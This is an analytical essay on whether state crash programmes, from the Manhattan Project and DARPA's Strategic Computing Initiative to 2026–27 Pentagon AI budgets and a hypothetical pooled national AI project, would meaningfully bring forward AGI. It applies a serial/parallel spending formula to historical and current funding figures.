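The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* also looked at American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $4.4 billion a year and Apollo about $7 billion. Energy research received just under $3.4 billion a year after the first shock, not far below the Manhattan Project, but people generally regard it as less successful than either. The bomb and the Moon rocket had a single customer that would pay almost anything for them. A new source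 of energy has to compete with oil and coal on price, and research funding can't guarantee that it will succeed. AI has both customers who would pay almost anything and customers who care about price, so an AI programme might reach a military goal quickly and still be slow to change the rest of the economy.

NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, gives a rough idea of how long a landing takes with less money. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) reports that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing. Dreier projects that Artemis, counting from 2017, will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing. That landing is currently planned for 2028, roughly 11 years after the start.

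Apollo thus spent about three and a half times as much per year. With λ at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the formula predicts that spending at that rate would cut an 11-year project to about seven and a half years, compared with the eight years Apollo took. This match gives the formula some support, but it is partly luck. Artemis engineers already know that a landing is possible and have half a century of better technology. Their programme also has different aims, and its schedule may slip again.

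### Whether public money adds research or displaces it

In the formula, multiplying spending by m multiplies research by m. Crowding out would make research grow by less, because some of the extra money would go into higher pay or replace private research spending. Economists have studied this effect for decades, but the budget changes in their data are far smaller than those in a crash programme.

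Most spending on research and development (R&D) goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a physicist, so a government that suddenly wants more research bids for much the same group of people. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared federal R&D spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in a large US household survey. It found that federal spending raised those wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers.

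According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, and civil and mining engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises. A general boom in demand for engineers is therefore less likely to explain the result. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. He also saw direct crowding out, since a computer company with no federal contracts still had to pay its electrical engineers more.

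If the error is at the top of his range, a hundredfold increase in spending would buy about 67 times as much research, and the ten-year project in the main example would take 3.9 years instead of 3.7. Higher wages on this scale would waste a lot of money but add little time to the project. However, a crash programme might push wages up far more than an ordinary budget increase does. A government that tried to hire a hundred times as many AI researchers would run out of candidates long before it ran out of money. Advanced chips could also run short, because manufacturers need years to build new factories.

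Newer evidence supports the idea that research staff are hard to hire in large numbers. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2025) estimates how many more inventors US firms can attract by paying more. It finds that firms face a limited supply, and that large employers have the most power to keep wages down by hiring fewer people. In its model, this power lowers annual US growth by 0.2 percentage points because firms employ too few researchers. A state programme that outbid those firms might therefore bring some extra people into research, as well as taking people from other projects. But it would also be an unusually large employer, and would face the same rising cost for each additional hire.

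Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that government-funded R&D increases private R&D, the opposite of what Goolsbee feared. They used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more useful than it is, so the economists used changes in defence R&D that they could predict from national military budgets, which depend more on security than on an industry's prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to roughly 5% more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm, and productivity also rose.

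Both findings can be true. A company with a defence contract may spend more of its own money on a related product while another struggles to find engineers. Some of any rise in private R&D spending may also go to higher pay for the same staff. Moretti and colleagues' result is still more relevant to a crash programme in one respect, because it suggests that companies working on the government's chosen technology tend to add to the effort. Goolsbee's warning applies more to research elsewhere, including any that competes for the same people.

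The Second World War offers a case closer in scale to a crash programme. Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, paid companies and universities for research on radar, medicines and much else. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) traced the inventions that came out of these contracts and compared later innovation in the places and technologies that had received more or less of the money. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) summarises their work as showing that the wartime programmes spurred the growth of technology clusters after the war and innovation in the long term. Gross and Sampat also found that American innovation overall shifted towards the fields the agency had funded. These findings show little sign of lasting crowding out in the funded places and fields, but the shift suggests that other kinds of research lost some ground.

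### Defence and civilian research

Fieldhouse and Mertens's study separates military from civilian money. They examined the history of every major change in the research budgets of five US agencies since World War II and excluded changes that might have been responses to the state of the economy. They then tracked what happened in the 15 years after each remaining change.

The December 2025 version of the paper estimates that civilian research returns between 140 and 210% to the economy. An increase in civilian research that adds 1% to the government's stock of R&D eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2%. For defence research, the main estimates show a productivity gain between two and eight years after the increase, but it fades, and there is no clear gain in the long run. By contrast, Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico (2025) found that increases in military spending as a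 whole raise productivity in the long run, which they attributed to a rise in the share of government spending that goes to R&D.

The weak result for defence is little evidence of whether military money can speed up a chosen technology. Fieldhouse and Mertens measure benefits to the rest of the economy, and an atomic bomb adds nothing to business productivity however quickly a government builds it. They offer two explanations for the difference. Much military research is secret, so other people can't build on it, and up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar goes on development, meaning new or improved products, while a larger share of civilian increases goes on basic research. A crash programme would probably share both features. Secrecy between its own teams would also lower λ.

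Their figures on private research are more useful here. For every extra dollar in the stock of defence R&D, the private stock rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, then fell to as much as 88 cents below what it would otherwise have been. Companies seem to do more research while the funding lasts and less afterwards. Civilian government R&D also tended to grow after these increases, so the early rise isn't purely a response to defence. If the pattern held for AI, crowding out would come too late to slow a programme that finished within five years, but it would weaken private research after the programme ended.

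Apollo has had a similar reassessment. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimates how NASA's spending affected local economies. Because the money may have gone to places that were already doing well, the paper uses the rivalry with the Soviet Union and declassified CIA documents to identify research spending that came as a windfall. This spending raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. Some workers moved to the places that got the contracts, but not enough to suggest that the gains came mainly at the expense of other regions. The effects on the wider economy were modest. According to Florida State University (2026), Kantor and Whalley see the programme as a targeted industrial policy with real geopolitical benefits. The findings are fairly reassuring about crowding out, but they cover manufacturing, not the other research that NASA's engineers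 might have done.

### Delays in spending and training

The formula assumes that spending jumps to its new level on the first day. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, however, civilian research spending barely changes for the first year and a half after Congress approves an increase, and peaks after about six years. Defence spending builds up somewhat faster. Manhattan Project spending peaked within two years, far sooner than either. Its wartime priority helped, as did Groves's willingness to build before the science was finished.

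A delay before the full budget takes effect reduces the time that money saves. If the project in the main example continues at its old pace for the first two years, eight years of work remain. At the faster pace, that work takes almost three years, so the technology arrives after about five years instead of 3.7.

Training more scientists takes longer still. After an increase in civilian research budgets, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of people working in research rose by up to 0.5% over the next three to eight years. New doctorates in science and engineering began to rise clearly only after seven or eight years, which is about how long it takes to fund a new place and train a student. A four-year crash programme will therefore end before the students it attracts qualify. It has to rely on scientists already in the country, recruit others from abroad, as the United States did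 in the 1930s, or get machines to do some of the work.

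## Military programmes that came too early

Extra money shortens a project only if money can speed up the remaining work, and governments sometimes misjudge whether it can. The US military misjudged this with AI in the 1980s. It had made a similar mistake a generation earlier with a nuclear-powered aircraft.

### Why DARPA thought machine intelligence was close

The Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), formerly ARPA, spent just over $1 billion on it, in addition to its usual budget for computer research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished.

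Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought three fields were ready to advance together: chip design, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI software. Better chips would make possible faster computers, which would run programs that could interpret images, understand speech and reason.

Much of the urgency came from Japan, whose government had announced the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on this kind of technology. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". According to Roland and Shiman, many members of Congress were more alarmed by Japanese competition than by the Soviet Union. The competition also gave computer scientists a useful argument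 for more funding.

Kahn wanted to pay for promising research without saying in advance what it would produce. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had sounded out Congress and knew that he needed something more definite to sell. The plan of October 1983 therefore offered a machine to each of the armed services:

- **For the army,** a driverless scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, avoid obstacles and report what it found.
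- **For the air force,** a "pilot's associate" that would help with everything from navigation to tactics.
- **For the navy,** a battle management system that would estimate the enemy's strength, simulate possible attacks and explain its advice.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply large numbers of if–then rules to imitate a human specialist. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The scout vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Its vision system would need a computer at least 250 times as fast as those available. Even a program that applied enough rules at the required speed might still have been unable to drive.

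An earlier draft had stated that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". As Roland and Shiman point out, nobody can schedule a breakthrough. The engineers designing the vehicle had to plan for components that other teams had not yet invented.

The people who judged the field to be ready also stood to benefit from that judgement. Kahn asked experts to forecast what their fields could achieve in five or ten years, most of whom came from the research community that DARPA already funded. Allen Newell, a leading AI researcher, boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves", referring to Kahn's office. Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist who opposed the programme's military aims, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype". Many others in the field doubted DARPA's claims but welcomed the money.

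### What the billion dollars bought

Computer hardware made the most visible progress. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, a computer with up to about 65,000 simple processors, which reached 5.2 billion arithmetic operations a second in 1991. An Intel machine from another DARPA project beat that speed two months later. But these computers were very hard to program for most purposes, and the Connection Machine's manufacturer went bankrupt. About 90% of its machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology* (2003), John Alic's review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology.

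The results in AI were uneven. By 1989 one program could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as the person talked. Roland and Shiman judge that work on speech and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. Vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments. Researchers could not find a method that reliably turned millions of data points from a camera into an understanding of the scene. They also could not combine the abilities of expert systems in one general-purpose program.

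DARPA cancelled the scout vehicle and the pilot's associate, although Carnegie Mellon University kept a related vehicle running for research. The navy got two useful planning systems. DART, a logistics tool added to the programme later, cut the time needed to plan a large military move from days or weeks to hours. In 1990 the US military used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Some people have said that DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI.

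The programme also trained people. It supported MOSIS, a service started in 1979 that manufactured chips designed by university researchers and students. Roland and Shiman count such shared resources among the programme's clearest successes. But it omitted networking for most of its life. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding.

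Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its managers could not connect its parts. Apollo's engineers also had to make many parts work together, but they already had those parts or could obtain them. DARPA's researchers still had to invent some of theirs, so no one could plan how everything would fit together. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, likewise suggests that many of the goals were premature.

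Poor management is another possible explanation. DARPA's managers tried at least eight ways of running the programme, Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. But DARPA also produced much faster computers in those years, and its AI researchers still could not use them to build the general machine intelligence Kahn wanted. This suggests that a lack of ideas did more harm than bad management, although the hardware work also had steadier leadership. In terms of the speed-up formula, DARPA shortened the parallel work, such as building hardware, but not the serial work of finding new ideas.

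The disappointment hurt AI research. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut its AI funding because he preferred to back fields that were already making progress. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored the money after leading AI researchers persuaded him that the field's survival depended on it. Even so, DARPA shifted its attention to supercomputers for scientific problems such as weather prediction, and the field entered another "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith in AI. A premature programme can therefore delay the technology it was meant to hasten, and so give safety researchers more time, though nobody knows how much this winter slowed progress.

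Alic thinks it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because the benefits of such research can take decades to appear. That is a fair judgement of the whole investment, but the argument about military funding is about whether money brings a particular technology sooner, and this money did not produce machine intelligence within the planned ten years.

The programme was also small. It cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002% of US GDP, about one two-hundredth of the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. It is therefore better evidence that a government can misjudge a technology than that a much larger programme would have failed.

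### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered bomber could, in principle, fly for days without refuelling and reach any target in the world from bases in the United States. The air force and the Atomic Energy Commission worked on one from 1946 to 1961. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, put the cost at $1.04 billion in its 1963 review.

In an ordinary jet engine, burning fuel heats the air that pushes the aircraft forward. In a nuclear-powered one, a reactor would heat the air instead, either directly or through a circulating liquid metal. The reactor had to be extremely hot but also small, because a larger reactor needed a larger and heavier radiation shield.

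In 1948 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a "strong probability" that some version of nuclear-powered flight was achievable with enough money and skilled people. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a history of the programme, gives the group's estimate as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. General Electric, the engine contractor, was more optimistic, and in 1951 it expected to deliver the first power plant within five years for $188 million.

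In 1953 an air force scientific committee advised halving the programme because the technology did not justify the level of activity. Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two* says that the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, a sceptic, abruptly cancelled the planned test flights. Within two years, the air force was asking for an even harder project, a nuclear-powered bomber that could fly at supersonic speed near its target and be ready for service in 1963. Engineers found that the available materials would make the aircraft too heavy and its supersonic range too short. The government cancelled the bomber in December 1956 but continued the research.

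Ten months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a congressional subcommittee cited it when it urged President Eisenhower to support the nuclear aircraft. The satellite showed that Soviet engineers could build powerful rockets, but not that anyone could build a reactor light and hot enough for a useful bomber. General Electric studied a design in a Soviet book and found the figures realistic, but saw no sign that the engine was under development. After an expert panel advised against an accelerated programme, Eisenhower rejected proposals for an early flight. He thought a quick demonstration would divert effort from building an aircraft with some military use.

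President Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft programme in March 1961, saying that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". By then engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground and flown a working reactor aboard a conventionally powered bomber, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission said that the research on shielding and heat-resistant materials had been valuable to the space programme.

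A government can correctly judge that a technology will work and still be wrong to think it worth a crash programme. An early study concluded that nuclear-powered flight was technically feasible, and it may have been right. It was harder to establish whether a nuclear aircraft would be better than an ordinary one. In 1959 the Pentagon's head of research judged that a nuclear aircraft built with available materials would have no military use.

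GAO criticised the frequent changes of objective, and the Defense Department agreed that they had done considerable damage. A stable goal might have helped researchers find the missing materials sooner. Kennedy also stopped the work before the 15 years estimated in 1948 had passed, when the programme had spent about half the predicted cost. The plan for a bomber in 1956 or 1963 was premature, but the programme's cancellation does not prove that the aircraft was impossible.

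### Recognising a premature attempt

In both cases, officials funded a technology they believed was within reach, but the funding did not produce the promised machines. The first two claims of the argument can therefore be true even when the third, that money speeds up development, is false.

Levin and Maas accept that DARPA wrongly thought it was on the runway to AGI, and they think governments may make the same mistake again. They reply that states would still be right eventually if nine attempts were premature and a tenth succeeded. The numbers are illustrative, but the logic is sound. Later attempts also benefit from what earlier ones discovered, so a run of failures is weak evidence about the next attempt.

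The possibility of a well-timed crash programme matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose that AGI is 15 years away, and that such a programme would cut this to five. If a new programme has a one-in-ten chance of being well timed, and would otherwise change nothing, the average wait falls only to 14 years. But the actual wait will be either 15 years or five, so safety researchers who plan for 14 will probably be ready a year early, with a one-in-ten chance of being nine years late.

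When the programme starts, they want to know which case they are in. The table compares what people could have known about these two programmes and the atomic bomb.

| Question | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Strategic Computing, 1983 | Nuclear bomber, 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a calculation that the finished product would work? | Yes, from measured properties of uranium | No. The plan had targets for speed, but no known link between speed and intelligence | Only in part. Performance depended on materials still under development |
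| Were there ways round the main obstacles? | Yes. There were two bomb materials and several ways to produce them | Yes for hardware, but no proven approach to general vision or reasoning | There were two engine designs, but both needed better materials |
| What did expert reviewers think? | Doubtful in early 1941, convinced by the end of the year | Optimistic, but many depended on DARPA funding | Favourable in 1948 and 1955, critical in 1953 |
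| What had a rival demonstrated? | Nothing, though the Americans feared German progress | Nothing. Japan had announced a programme | Nothing |

Expert opinion is not a reliable guide. Reviewers were too pessimistic about the atomic bomb in early 1941 and too hopeful about the nuclear-powered bomber in 1955. A rival's spending can also mislead. The Fifth Generation project strengthened Japan's computer industry, but the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. Even some supporters of DARPA's programme thought that Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start. In the all-pay auction, news of a rival's programme should increase L, the harm a government fears, much more than p, its own chance of success.

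Two of Levin and Maas's six signals would have been misleading in 1983. DARPA had a detailed list of sub-problems, with dates, and governments were suddenly spending more on AI, so the field would have seemed close to the runway. The production function, which links resources to results, would have been a better guide, because nobody could say how much better a vehicle would drive if its computer ran ten times as fast. Today's developers can make some forecasts of this kind, though not for AGI itself, so the same kind of failure is less likely now.

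A programme can need a breakthrough without being premature. The plutonium bomb needed one, implosion, but the Manhattan Project could have produced a uranium bomb without it. DARPA had no way to build its scout vehicle without a major advance in computer vision. It is therefore useful to ask whether at least one route to a proposed AGI programme's goal uses only methods that already work.

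## State and private money in AI in 2026

DARPA paid for much of the AI research of the 1980s, so a mistake in its plans could affect the whole field. In 2026, private companies pay for almost all frontier AI. Whether military money speeds up development therefore depends on how much a government could add to what those companies already spend. The US military has asked for a lot of money for AI, but most of it would go to drones, computers and the use of existing models, and Congress has not approved the largest sums.

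### The $13.4 billion for 2026

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists the sum under "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems", and much of it had little to do with AI. People sometimes cite this request as the Pentagon's budget for AI and autonomy. At a press briefing on the budget, a reporter asked for the total AI request, and a senior official answered with the figure for autonomy.

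The official then broke the figure down, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Uncrewed aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion, or 70% of the total. Boats took $1.7 billion, underwater vehicles $734 million and ground vehicles $210 million. The remaining $1.2 billion was for software that helps these machines work together. A remotely operated aircraft may contain no AI. The Department of Defense's transcript, *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, shows that the officials gave only one sum for AI by name in their opening remarks, which was $200 million for "automation and AI" to speed up the department's financial audits.

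It is hard to tell how much of the request Congress approved. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered through the budget, so no single vote settled the total. The request also depended on money from a separate law, passed in July 2025, that gave defence $156.2 billion for all purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

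Congress then added $3.7 billion for early-stage military research in its regular defence bill, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). Besides AI, the money also covers new materials, hypersonic engines, sensors and defences against drones. Even if all of it went to AI, it would be spread over many small projects in several armed services.

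### The AI Arsenal and the rest of the 2027 request

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion in military funding for fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion would come from regular annual appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority.

The second part contains all the big new sums for AI and drones. The table shows how the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides them.

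| Item | Request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Secure data centres, AI chips and supercomputers |
| Other AI infrastructure | $16.5 billion | Equipment and running costs at the agency that operates the military's networks |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics and training |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
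| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The Pentagon wants to use the AI Arsenal to replace scattered groups of AI chips with a planned network of its own. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes hardened data centres at several sites, all cleared for highly secret work. The wider infrastructure plan includes computing centres near the main military commands and smaller units in containers for use in the field.

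Most of this money goes to adopting AI. A commander who wants an AI model to read secret intelligence reports needs a secure computer to run it on, but the company that built the model has already done the frontier development. The plan also mentions a "strategic training core", so the military could train models of its own. That training might consist of adapting a company's model to military data, which takes much less compute than building a new one.

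No item in the table is openly for building a more capable general model. The classified $2.4 billion could include such work, but even the full amount is less than 0.4% of what large US technology firms planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

The speed of the increase is more striking than its purpose. The equipment in the second row, for which $4.2 billion is requested, had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) shows that the account containing the AI Arsenal would grow from $2.1 billion in 2026 to $30.7 billion. Only $0.2 billion of that would come from regular appropriations.

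Funding for drones would grow even faster. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the office in charge of them received $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion under the request, about 240 times as much. This is the closest thing to a crash programme in the budget, and it aims to buy and operate large numbers of fairly cheap machines. A government that thinks AI is very important in war can still spend most of its money on weapons that use modest AI.

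If Congress approved the whole request, AI infrastructure and the two smaller AI items would make up 3.4% of the military budget. Rodriguez's guest put AI's share at roughly 1%.

### What Congress has done with the request

By November 2026 the AI Arsenal was still a proposal. The House Appropriations Committee called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee's bill gives the drone office $1 billion, roughly what remains of the $54.6 billion without the reconciliation money.

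To save some programmes, Senate appropriators wrote a bill that moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term missile contracts and $9.4 billion for missile defence among the priorities moved. The remainder, less than $19 billion, could not pay for the AI Arsenal in full.

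Officials and senators disagree about whether one-off funding suits this kind of project. At the 2025 briefing, a defence official argued that companies would find reconciliation money more useful than an annual budget because the Pentagon has ten years to spend it and can use it more flexibly. The official also expected it to arrive sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after Congress passed the law, and that companies need steady funding before they will invest in new production.

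The senators have the better evidence so far, at least on speed. A year's delay matters more for AI than for missiles, because newer chips do more computation for the same price. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has acknowledged that without the extra money the Pentagon "just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast" (Defense Daily, *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*).

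### Directives and new bodies

Presidents and defence secretaries can set priorities by order without Congress, and have done so several times since late 2025. These orders show more official interest in AI than the approved budgets do, but the orders mostly direct agencies to use AI, and none can supply new money.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, which the administration compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a shared AI platform for research. The comparison has some basis, since the department succeeded the agency that took over the atomic bomb plants. But the mission aims to use AI to speed up science, including work on energy and national security. It could help AI development indirectly, for instance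 by improving chips or power supply.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy was also about using AI. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a plan to increase adoption and experimentation throughout the department. The strategy's Pace-Setting Projects are meant to produce quick, practical results and push the department to build up the data, computers and staff it needs.

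In June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told all the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It grouped its instructions under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that an $87.6 billion emergency budget request later that month contained no dedicated money for the AI software the memorandum called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail.

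Lackey works for Onebrief, a company that sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges its interest in the matter. He says commands usually pay for such software from the same accounts that cover training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts. A military emergency can therefore take money away from AI when commanders need fuel and repairs first.

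The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate policy that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The change of name is therefore not evidence that officials have judged superintelligence feasible, which the first claim of the argument requires.

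Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Michael is a member. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said, "The risk of not being first is high." This risk is L in the all-pay auction, the feared harm that also mattered most in the hydrogen bomb decision.

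### China's spending

China does not publish its total military spending on AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used the military's purchasing records to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year. The estimate is now old, and secret contracts could make the true figure much higher.

In 2025 Bank of America forecast that capital spending on AI across China's economy would reach as much as $98 billion that year, with the government providing up to $56 billion. Much of this spending would be civilian. This is only one bank's forecast, but it suggests that the state pays for a far larger share of AI in China than in the United States.

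Comparing budgets may also make China look further behind than it is. Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, or training their own models to imitate them at a fraction of the cost. He put the American lead at six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If he is right, some of what American companies spend also speeds up Chinese AI development.

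### What $30 billion adds to private spending

Private investors put $285.9 billion into US AI companies in 2025. Large US technology firms planned more than $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and their chips. Adding the two sums could count some money twice, because AI developers may spend investors' money on renting computers from these firms.

The $650 billion is the better baseline for the speed-up formula, because it is closest to what the Pentagon wants to buy. Suppose that AGI is five years away at this rate of spending and that the state adds $30 billion a year, about the cost of the AI Arsenal. Spending then rises from $650 billion to $680 billion, so m is 680/650, or about 1.05. With λ at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the formula that divides work into serial and parallel parts gives

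5 × [0.3 + 0.7/(680/650)^0.5] ≈ 4.92 years

The state's money saves about 0.08 years, or four weeks.

Other guesses about λ and s hardly change this conclusion. The saving is between six and seven weeks if λ is 0.8, and just under six weeks if λ stays at 0.5 and none of the work is serial. The effect is small because $30 billion is small next to $650 billion.

The next table keeps the original values and changes only the amount of state money.

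| Extra state spending each year | Time saved out of five years |
|---|---|
| $15 billion, half the AI Arsenal | 2 weeks |
| $30 billion, about the whole AI Arsenal | 4 weeks |
| $46 billion, all the AI infrastructure requested | 6 weeks |
| $244 billion, NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo | 6 months |
| $620 billion | 1 year |

The four-week estimate is generous in two ways. It assumes that the state spends $30 billion every year, but the Pentagon has asked for the AI Arsenal money once. It also assumes that the money funds frontier development, when most of it would pay for computers to run existing models. If the military only uses those computers to run models it has bought, the direct time saving could be close to zero. However, not all of the firms' capital spending is for AI. If only $400 billion of it were, the same $30 billion would save about six weeks.

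The formula gives a much larger effect for China. If the state provides $56 billion of $98 billion, spending is 2.3 times what it would be without the state, and a five-year project finishes about 14 months sooner. This estimate treats civilian and military money alike and assumes that private firms would not have filled any of the gap. Chinese developers also cannot freely buy the best American chips, so their spending may speed up development less. Even if the effect is much smaller than estimated, the argument about state funding fits China better than the United States.

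### Influence that does not appear in the budget

A government can use other methods besides funding to speed up AI. The formula counts only money, so it misses several of these methods and may understate the state's influence.

A developer may have the chips for a new data centre but have to wait for a power connection. If the rest of the project depends on that connection and officials approve it three months earlier, the project finishes three months earlier. That is about three times the saving from the AI Arsenal, and it requires only some administrative work. The same applies to building permits and environmental reviews, although a faster permit does not help a developer that is waiting for chips.

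Governments can also control who gets chips, by restricting exports or ordering a manufacturer to serve some customers first. Neither step creates more chips in the short run, so it speeds up one developer at the expense of another. This could still bring AGI forward if the favoured developer is already in the lead. Export limits could also slow the field down if they reduced the revenue that chipmakers invest in new factories.

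A government's promise to buy can bring in private money, because investors are more willing to fund a data centre when a government has agreed to rent part of it for ten years. If such promises led the large technology firms to raise capital spending by 10%, the formula gives a saving of eight or nine weeks, even before the government paid anything. Loans have a similar effect. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $20 billion to support lending to companies important to defence, under a law that allows up to $200 billion of such loans. Critical minerals and weapons factories will probably receive much of that, but the method would also work for AI infrastructure.

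The Pentagon has limited power as a customer. Lackey cites an estimate that new defence technology companies receive less than 1% of its contract spending. The leading AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they can refuse some of the Pentagon's terms, as the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses showed.

### How much a national project could add

The most powerful step would be to pool the compute that companies already own. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what this might achieve, and was written for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. It considers a national project that the US government starts, that combines private AI resources, and that spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Berg and Ho were not predicting or recommending such a project.

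Their first estimate starts from a budget. NASA at its peak received about 0.8% of GDP, which would have been $244 billion a year in 2025. Berg and Ho assumed that a project spends this much for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys rises by 30% a year. In terms of what chips cost in the first year, the hardware would be worth

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion

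At that price, each dollar bought about 22 billion arithmetic operations a second. The project would run all its chips on a single model for 100 days, at 40% of their maximum speed. It would also use less precise arithmetic, which doubles the number of operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁹.

As a check, they projected the American stock of AI chips from Nvidia's sales. By this projection, a project that took over most of the stock would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times the most compute anyone was thought to have used to train a model by July 2025.

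In an earlier report, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until the end of the decade. At that pace, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so a run of this size would arrive in the second half of 2029. The national project would bring it forward by about two years. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing resources would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which is roughly one year's growth, or about half of that gain.

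Electricity looked like the main physical obstacle. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and a power station of over 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build. But companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could direct much of this to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of others. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, so legal authority would matter more than the budget in securing electricity.

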